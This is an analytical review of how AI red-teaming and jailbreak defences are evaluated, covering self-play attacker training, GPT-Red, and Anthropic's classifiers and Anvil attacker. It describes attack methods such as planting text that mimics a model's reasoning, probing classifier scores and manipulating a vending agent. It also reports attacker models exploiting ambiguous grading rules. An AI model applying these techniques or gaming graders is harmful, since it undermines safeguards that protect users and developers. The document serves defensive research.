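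He, Wang and colleagues trained agents to check each action against the user's request, and report that six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time. *SecPO* (2026) reports that training a model on adaptive attacks reduced the attacks' average success rate from 92.6% to 9.2%.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents another trained defence, claims robustness only against fixed attacks and treats adaptive ones as a separate question. Its researchers tried PISmith's method, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never received any reward and so learned nothing. They left these runs out of their results rather than report a success rate of zero, because an attacker's failure to learn is not evidence that a defence is robust. The same problem might have limited the attacker in the SecOPD test, although that attacker succeeded often enough to have something to learn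 from.

New tests by other groups confirm that fixed attacks understate the risk, but the gap varies. He, Wang and colleagues used two small models to test seven of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. They compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. These gaps may be too large, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. On the other hand, their attacks may have been weaker than Nasr and colleagues', and such small models may fail to complete some injected tasks even after they start following the injected instructions.

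Defences that don't rely on a model's judgement have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets, generated by a program that kept changing its strategy. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works when programmers can specify exactly what to look for, which is much harder with harmful advice.

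It is less clear how well code can control an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and similar systems in which the attacker knows the rules the code enforces. In June 2026, its researchers still considered it an open question whether such systems would survive a strong attack of this kind.

The newest evidence concerns recent Gemini models, which had seemed almost immune. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks saved from a public human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on these models. Resending old attacks amounts to a fixed test of a new model. The Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker in which 16 copies of a model work in eight teams, share notes and see one another's best attempts.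 Together, the copies can query the target up to 320 times.

The injected tasks were harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the injected text tries to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. A model can't reject such a task as dangerous, so the attack success rates may be higher than they would be for harmful tasks. The team also turned off the defences that normally surround Gemini.

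In the main test, which allowed 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon blocked every attack by older Gemini models. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and in 34% with all 320 queries.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also a more successful attacker when it could read the target's private reasoning. Its success rate rose from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon, and from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself. Customers usually can't see this reasoning, so 0% and 27% are more realistic figures for an outside attacker.

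Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attacker on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the model's surrounding defences switched on. It succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries, while a publicly available attack succeeded in two. On the team's own scenarios, without those defences, the strongest attacker had beaten the same model in 97% of cases within 150 queries. The two tests also used different tasks, attacker models and query budgets, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the defences.

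## Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to use only the attack that works best. If role-play succeeds 60% of the time and translation 50%, the attacker may write only role-play attacks. If the defender is trained too, and role-play's success rate drops to 20%, translation becomes the better attack. The attacker then switches to translation, and the defender has to learn to resist that as well.

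Researchers call training the attacker and defender together self-play, after programs that learned board games by playing against copies of themselves. The Active Attacks method described earlier is similar, but it retrains the target only at intervals, whereas self-play keeps updating both models. The defender may forget how to resist role-play attacks while it learns to resist translation attacks. The two models could then cycle through the same attacks and defenses without either improving.

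### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one language model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a given request. Half the requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and half are similar but harmless, such as one for a program that reads public government files. As the defender, the model answers the rewritten request, and a judge model labels the result. The defender gains points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it can also win by provoking a needless refusal, and the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

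Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, no prompt can draw a harmful reply. The defender scores above zero for a good reply, zero for a bare refusal and below zero for a harmful reply. It can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt drew a harmful reply, the attacker could push that average below zero by sending only that prompt. The attacker would then gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at equilibrium.

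The guarantee holds only at an exact equilibrium, which real training doesn't reach, and "harmful" means whatever the judge model labels as harmful. A defender that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee.

In the experiments, an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the attacker and defender trained together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This variety depended on letting each role plan privately before writing. Self-play without private planning produced the least varied attacks, so a defender that keeps learning does not by itself keep an attacker varied.

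Self-play also helped the defender, though not on every test. The researchers compared it with ordinary safety training on a fixed set of attacks, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests, the model originally failed 74% of the time. Ordinary training reduced this to 51% and self-play to 37%. On DAN, another set of jailbreaks, both methods ended at about 10%.

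Attackers not used in training still sometimes succeeded. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 22% to 11%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%.

### AdvGRPO: keeping two models in step

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate models for the two roles. Their method, AdvGRPO, applies GRPO to both. Before any joint training, the Microsoft researchers trained attackers alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They compared these with untrained attackers, using both the ordinary model with the same instructions and a copy whose safety training had been removed. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for attackers built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

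| Attacker | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Safety training removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained with AdvGRPO | 79.5% | 91.0% |

The stripped copy did slightly worse than the ordinary one. At least at this size, a model that does not refuse to attack still has to learn how. A newer Qwen model that reasons before it answers gained even more from training, going from 0.5% to 71% with a single message. At first, its reasoning often identified the task as adversarial and it held back, so the researchers added a reward for reasoning that stayed on the task.

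Joint training is harder because one model can get too far ahead of the other. When both models started from scratch, the defender got ahead because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Almost every attack then failed, which left both models with little to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. The two models then took turns, each training for ten steps while the other stayed frozen.

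AdvGRPO also changes how the rewards combine. The attacker gets one score for how far the reply meets its goal and another for the quality of its prompt. Suppose four attacks score 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 for success and 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for quality. Adding the scores directly gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, so the update would discourage the only attack that made any progress. AdvGRPO instead converts each kind of score to an advantage before adding them. With equal weights, the totals become 0.73, 0.42, −1.58 and 0.42, and the attack that made progress has the highest total. It would get the same total if its 0.1 were only noise in the judge's scoring.

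The researchers removed the measures one at a time and trained every version three times. None of the runs broke down, although an earlier team had found GRPO unstable for this purpose. The measures mainly affected how safe the defender became. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it 22% of the time with the full method, 23% when the models swapped after every step, 30% without the separate scoring and 32% without the head start. The last two results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 17 points, so three runs are too few to tell how much either measure helps.

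Training against a larger attacker made the defender safer but more cautious. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against an attacker of the same size lowered its failure rate on WildJailbreak from 86% to 32%, and training it against an attacker twice as large lowered the rate to 21%. The defender answered 89% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones after training with the larger attacker, compared with 96% after training with the smaller one.

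AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, even though the defender kept learning. The researchers tried two techniques for keeping its choice of words more random, but neither solved the problem, because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy. They suspect this lack of variety is why the finished defender still failed on 24% of the DAN jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacks it trained on. One of the remedies they propose is training the attacker against several defenders instead of one.

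### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI had already tried several defenders in GPT-Red, the largest published example of self-play for safety. Wallace and colleagues tried to give the attacker roughly the powers a real attacker would have. In an indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files. It can't change privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the text it will change. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

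GPT-Red writes its attack to a file and passes the file to a tool that runs the defender. The tool inserts the attack at a fixed position and returns a record of what the defender did, often with token probabilities and a judge's feedback. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It also has a command line, so it can write a script that tests many variants at once. In one exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by dividing the possibilities into groups and narrowing them down. If each round splits the remaining PINs into ten groups, four rounds are enough to find any of the 10,000 PINs.

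Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a place in the defender's work where an outsider could plausibly plant text.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid one earns nothing.
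5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. Graders score both models, and reinforcement learning updates them.

For prompt injections, the defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task, so it can't succeed by ignoring everything it reads. Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training for browsing, coding, email and other office work, with a place added for the attack. The researchers therefore had a wide range of realistic settings without having to invent each one.

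The validity checks prevent GPT-Red from earning rewards by altering things that no outsider could reach. Some checks are ordinary code and others are language models. A check may require the planted text to match the format of the tool's output or to stay under a certain length. In jailbreak tasks, the checks reject an attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information.

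Attackers still found gaps in the grading. In one direct injection task, the system prompt banned emojis and symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules like this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company later improved the grading of these tasks to make such tricks harder.

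GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues compare its training compute with that of OpenAI's other large training runs but don't give a figure. They mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools. An attacker without those skills would be of little use in a new setting.

### One defender or many

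In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, and the attacker often mode-collapsed. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, largely solved the problem.

An attacker that faces several defenders can succeed more often if it first tests which one it is facing. Suppose there are three defenders and three attacks, and each attack works 90% of the time on a different defender and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds about 37% of the time on average. An attacker that first identifies the defender and then uses the matching attack succeeds 90% of the time. With a single defender, the test would waste queries, and the attacker would do best by repeating one attack.

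The researchers checked this by training an attacker against nine defenders and replaying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to fit them to the target. All nine defenders were frozen, so the variety came from using different defenders rather than from defenders that learned.

This does not prove that the attacker knows several ways to break any one defender, since it could have learned a single trick for each of the nine. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks vary a great deal even within the same task, but they judged this by reading examples rather than measuring it.

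### Tests of GPT-Red as an attacker

Several experiments are meant to separate the effect of training from the effect of the query tool. The comparison of sequential and independent queries, described earlier, isolates the tool and shows that it helps even an untrained attacker. In that comparison, the attacker had to make a GPT-5 model break the instructions in its system or developer message.

To isolate the effect of training the attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against different attackers. They trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. They then tested the defenders on attacks held out from training. The defender from self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

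They also checked for a circular pattern in which each side forgets what it has learned. They saved copies of the attacker and the defender throughout a run and tested every saved attacker against every saved defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost all the defenders, so the attacker was building on its skills. An attacker trained against a fixed defender was strong against that defender but worse against others.

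To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection contest, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. They removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could write only one attack and not query the target. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between GPT-Red's 84% and the humans' 13%, mentioned earlier, therefore comes from the tool rather than from self-play.

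The 13% may also understate what the humans achieved together. OpenAI's announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues say the same comparison is between average success rates. If 13% is the average for individual human attacks, the share of scenarios that at least one person broke could be much higher. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people together broke every scenario, although most single attempts failed.

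Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. The contest could not test this, since it fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. An early version of GPT-Red did, however, find a new kind of attack. It wrote text that imitated the target's private reasoning, and the target treated the planted instructions as its own conclusions. Outside researchers independently discovered the same attack.

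GPT-Red's advantage is largest on hard tasks. In another test, it tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5, using the same tools, did as well on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed in more of them. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

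### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used its attacks, along with many other tasks, to train GPT-5.6. The results look very different depending on where the attacks came from.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the same scenarios | Just under 4% |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh with direct injections | 0.05% |
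| Replayed attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks and new kinds of task, held out from training | 11% to just under 50% |

The 0% in the top row comes from a static test that used attacks people had written for older models. The one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks based on GPT-5.6's responses, and it found some that worked in the same kind of scenario.

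The system card defines the 4% as GPT-Red's successful attacks divided by its queries to the defender, so it is an average over attempts, not the share of scenarios it broke. Because every failed draft counts, an attacker who keeps trying can do much better than 4%. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 54% of the time, though the real figure would be lower if the successes are concentrated in a few weak scenarios. The 4% can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1 to show how much safer OpenAI's models have become, because the announcement counts the 84% by scenario.

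OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and other defences that protect its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. Attacks planted in outside content are still a much bigger problem than those typed into a chat, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out.

The bottom row looks worst partly because the test was designed to be harder than the training. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and all the agentic coding tasks out of training. Some of the apparent failures come from errors or ambiguity in the grading.

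By then, OpenAI's older fixed tests were no longer informative. OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the new model resists 100% of known attacks planted in connected services such as email, but the older GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. Robustness to the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained identically except for GPT-Red's attacks. The small experiment with frozen and trained attackers comes closest to this.

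Another result also suggests that GPT-Red made a difference. Its training focused more on prompt injection than on jailbreaks. In the system card's jailbreak test, which used long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model) was only about as robust as GPT-5.5. A general improvement in safety training would probably have made Sol more robust to jailbreaks too.

### Training and testing with the same attacker

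A defender trained on one attacker's output may look safest when tested against that same attacker. Suppose 20 kinds of attack would work on a model, and the attacker produces only ten of them. After training on those ten, the defender could reduce this attacker's success rate to zero and still be vulnerable to the other ten. Mode collapse makes this worse because the attacker may then produce only one or two kinds.

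Holding out GPT-Red's strongest attacks shows that GPT-5.6 can resist harder attacks than it trained on, and holding out coding shows that it can do so in an unfamiliar setting. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both cases, so they probably share patterns with the ones used in training. The replayed human attacks came from a different source, but they were old and fixed.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, allows a better check. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of the direct ones. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, an outside AI security testing firm, try 1,810 attacks from the 2026 rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest. Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

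Astra was safer on both tests, but it improved much more against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while Gray Swan's success rate over 15 attempts fell about threefold. If those 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's rate per attempt would have fallen about 3.5-fold, so the number of attempts would explain little of the gap. We would expect such a gap if OpenAI's defenders are adapting partly to GPT-Red. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests used different tasks and Gray Swan's attacks were a selected set. Astra also had extra safeguards in Gray Swan's test, so the model alone may have improved by less than threefold.

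The Gray Swan result also suggests that GPT-5.6 is more vulnerable than it appeared in tests with older attacks. The model resisted every attack replayed from the 2025 contest, but newer attacks from the same kind of contest would break more than a quarter of the scenarios within 15 attempts.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with attackers that had not supplied any of its training data. One wrote half the prompts in a fixed test, and others adapted their attacks over several messages. OpenAI says the attackers in the adaptive test were quite different from those used in training, and that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. These results are stronger evidence than another round against GPT-Red would be, although OpenAI still built the attackers and chose which to hold out.

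Progress has not been steady. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report on those later models as saying that the company saw jailbreak resistance get worse and then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-Red tests because OpenAI keeps the attacker private. This is sensible, because anyone with a copy could use it against other companies' models. But the public then has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how strong GPT-Red is and how fairly it was used. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share the same weights, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker.

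GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 may also be low because it trained only against models up to GPT-5.5 and had no chance to learn the newer model's weaknesses. OpenAI says that further self-play has since found new attacks that break existing models. A more demanding test would train a new attacker against each finished model, as the SecOPD team did with PISmith's method. Outsiders could try this without GPT-Red if OpenAI let them send tens of thousands of hostile queries without closing their accounts.

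## Developers' tests against human experts and live traffic

An automated test is useful to a developer only if it predicts what attackers will achieve against the released product. The developer can check this by giving human experts the same task or by examining attacks in customer traffic. Anthropic has done both with the filters around its Claude models.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, especially those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written description of what to allow and what to block, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the user's messages, and another checks the reply as the target generates it, so the system can cut the reply off partway.

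The main automated test used 10,000 synthetic attack prompts. According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers switched on. A static test like this can show that the classifiers recognise many familiar tricks, but not how well they would withstand an attacker who had studied them. The 4.4% rate also doesn't show whether the 440 or so successes came from one template that nearly always works or from hundreds of unrelated failures.

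Anthropic also held a contest to look for a universal jailbreak. In the account that Willison quotes, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on all ten, and nobody found one. Some participants extracted harmful information, but none got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model would give. An attacker may need only one answer, so the contest is weak evidence about narrower attacks.

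In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), human testers attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but at first Anthropic had results for it only from synthetic prompts.

Anthropic then invited the public to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and earned a total of $55,000. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) believes it has since built the first automated attack to beat the classifiers, and recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

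Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new safety papers, some attacks got past the old classifiers because each one read only one side of the conversation. The successor uses a single classifier that reads each reply in context. Red-teamers found 0.019 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the old system and 0.009 in the new one.

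The rate was about one vulnerability per 53,000 queries for the old system and one per 111,000 for the new. If discoveries come at random, a test of 10,000 queries would find nothing 83% of the time with the old system and 91% with the new. A test that small could hardly distinguish the two systems, and finding no vulnerabilities in either would be weak evidence of its safety.

### Anvil against the bug bounties

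Attackers can spend months looking for weaknesses in a released model, while its developer may have only hours or days to test it before release. Anthropic therefore set a goal to build, by January 2027, an automated system whose findings were more substantial overall than those of its human bug bounties. It announced in an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had met the goal early. In November it presented the system under the name Anvil and reported many more results, which 凤凰网 describes in detail.

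Anvil runs many independent Claude agents in parallel against the target and its classifiers. Researchers can suggest strategies for the agents to start with. Each agent then revises its requests over many turns, based on how the target responds. One of Anvil's tools probes the classifier's scores, which ordinary customers don't see. These scores can show an agent how close a blocked request came to getting through.

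Anvil appears to be a prompted attacker with good tools, unlike GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack models. 凤凰网 attributes Anvil's success mainly to Claude's reasoning and agentic abilities. Neither that account nor Anthropic's roadmap mentions training Anvil to attack, though neither rules it out.

Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biology classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 pairings. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

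These results are not all independent, because an attack on one generation of classifier may also work on the next. However, Anvil won against at least two of the three generations on every question. Even counting each question once, an attacker no better than the humans would have about a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. Comparing each side's best results also favours the side that makes more attempts, but Anvil's jailbreaks were still more severe on average when both sides made the same number of requests.

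Anvil also did better at finding universal jailbreaks. Anthropic compared Anvil's three with the two best that people had submitted in the latest bounty, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

People nevertheless tried a wider range of strategies than Anvil. Anthropic sampled attack records from both and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People used 48 of these and Anvil used 36, including 30 that both used.

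Anvil was better than people at carrying out strategies, with the higher average score on 21 of the 30 that both used. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Given its results on the shared strategies, Anvil might also do better than people with those 18 if researchers supplied them as starting points, so they still matter to a developer. The counts are rough, because they come from samples and Claude did the sorting. A strategy that seems unique to one side may appear in the other side's unsampled records.

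### Anvil on hacking tasks

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Anvil had to get a guarded Claude model to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment, rather than just give a dangerous answer. It also had to avoid setting off the classifiers. In ExploitBench V8, the hardest of the four sets of tasks, the target has to exploit old flaws in the Chrome browser. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task on this set.

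Anthropic invited outside experts to try six tasks on each of four model endpoints, again making 24 combinations. The experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic found from the records that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weak or no safeguards to write or run the attack code. Anthropic's definition of success required the guarded target to do every step, so only two of the 11 met it. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and its first successes came after half an hour to three and a half hours.

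Anthropic's rule makes sense for a test of the safeguards, because a helper model without safeguards could do the hard part of the attack. But real attackers can use helper models too, so the experts' 11 successes may be a better guide to what a criminal could do than the two that Anthropic accepted. A fair comparison would report both figures for both sides.

In a separate effort, two outside teams tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 over more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests and found no universal jailbreak. This is consistent with Anvil's results, since Anvil could use a different attack for every task.

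Anthropic also compared Anvil with its previous best attacker. With similar budgets, Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 tasks and the older system on 75. At least 43 of the 49 tasks the older system failed on were therefore vulnerable. The older system could take a conversation back to an earlier point, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies.

### Hidden reasoning as a test case

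Very few people try to build biological weapons, so a developer can't learn much about its biology filters from how often real attempts succeed. Theft of a model's reasoning is much more common. Claude models reason privately before they answer, and a competitor that extracts this reasoning can use it to train its own model, a practice called distillation. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

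Anthropic trained classifiers to block the extraction of a model's reasoning and used Anvil to test them. The agents tried to make the target reveal its reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Researchers scored each leak for completeness and counted those above a set threshold as substantial.

Human experts attacked the same kind of safeguard with about 2.04 million requests, and their first substantial leak came after about 102,200. Anvil sent about 132,000 requests over 649 sessions, and its first leak came after 435 requests. The claim that Anvil needed only 1/235 as many requests as people did is based on these two first leaks.

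The ratio is very uncertain because it compares only one event on each side. If substantial leaks came at random and at a steady rate, a 95% confidence interval for Anvil's advantage would run from about 6 times to more than 9,000 times. Anvil's results across its 76 target tasks are stronger evidence. It had succeeded on at least 38 of them by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks on the two sides were about equally severe.

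The human experts must also have relied heavily on software, because they averaged about one request per second over the little more than 27 hours they took to find their first leak. A request from a simple script costs much less than one that a Claude agent has reasoned about, so Anvil may look more efficient when measured by requests than by money.

### Three measures of one safeguard

As Anthropic improved the classifiers, it measured them by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt its attacks to the defences, and calculating how often extraction succeeded in real traffic from customers' programs.

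| Measure | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifiers missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil sent before half its sessions had a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The share of replayed attacks that got through fell about 79-fold. Anvil needed 3.4 times as many requests on Opus 5.5 and 3.0 times as many on Fable 5.1. If every request has the same small chance of success, that chance fell to roughly a third. In real traffic, attack success fell by a factor of 2.3 on Opus 5 and to zero on Fable 5.1.

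The replayed attacks alone suggested that the problem was almost solved. In live traffic, that was about right for Fable 5.1 but badly wrong for Opus 5, where about one attempt in 12 still succeeded. The adaptive test gave a more cautious picture, but it doesn't predict the live results precisely either. It showed similar gains on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, while the gains in live traffic differed greatly between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Only Fable 5.1 can be compared directly, because it is the only model in both the adaptive test and the live results.

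The zero success rate for Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000 failures, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

### Why the drop in traffic is only a correlation

Anthropic cautions that the fall in real extraction can't all be attributed to Anvil, because the company strengthened other defences in the same period. KultureGeek describes several of them. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic stopped API accounts created since 31 August from altering some earlier parts of a conversation. It also stopped older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning that newer ones had produced. It linked suspicious accounts by their wording, payment methods and timing, and banned tens of thousands, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting.

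Any of these could have reduced extraction without a better classifier. They also changed who was still attacking. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed, a success rate of 20%. If the company then bans a network behind 500 crude attempts, all of which failed, the rate doubles to 40%, although no more reasoning leaks out. If the company instead bans the most skilled group, the rate falls even though the classifier hasn't improved.

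The total amount of reasoning that leaks matters as well as the success rate. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the new defences together reduced suspected extraction by up to 99%, and KultureGeek gives a range of 90% to 99%. Those reductions are much larger than the fall in the success rate on Opus 5, as one would expect if bans and other restrictions accounted for much of the reduction. But the figures may cover different models and dates. KultureGeek adds that less extraction from Claude doesn't prove that the attackers gave up, since they may have moved to another company's models.

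A randomised trial could isolate the classifier's effect. Anthropic could assign half its accounts to the old version and half to the new at the same time, so that the other defences affected both halves equally. This would leave half its customers' traffic less protected, and attackers with accounts in both halves could use the weaker version. Running the new classifier silently on all traffic would be safer, but attackers would have no reason to adapt to a filter that never blocked them, so the results would probably overstate the classifier's effectiveness.

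A success rate measured on live traffic also counts only the attempts the company recognises, and a good attack may look like ordinary use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm right after replying. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so earlier figures for misuse in live traffic were presumably too low.

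Misuse is also rare, so even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of the flags could be wrong, as happens with a judge when few attacks succeed. Someone would have to check the flagged conversations before using them to estimate how often attacks succeed.

Filters also have no effect on traffic that bypasses them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap when the biology classifiers were not running on exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. Anvil could have tested those classifiers thoroughly without discovering the gap.

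### Attack cost as a measure of safety

Given enough requests, Anvil may break both an old classifier and a new one. Its attack success rate would then be 100% against both, even if the new one took three times as long to break. The number of requests needed is a better measure in such cases because it keeps rising as the defence improves.

Anthropic also counted the messages Anvil needed for the hacking tasks with the target's safeguards on and off. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold. Comparing the two counts separates the difficulty added by the safeguards from the difficulty of the task itself, which an attack success rate alone can't do.

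Tripling the number of requests an attacker needs gives more protection if the company is also watching for attackers. Without monitoring, a script can send thousands of requests overnight. If each hostile request carries a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the account banned, an attacker who needs 1,000 requests will finish before a ban 37% of the time, and one who needs 3,000 will finish only 5% of the time. More than 84% of Anvil's sessions on the hacking tasks included at least five attempts in a row to find the limit of what a classifier would allow, a pattern that monitoring might pick up.

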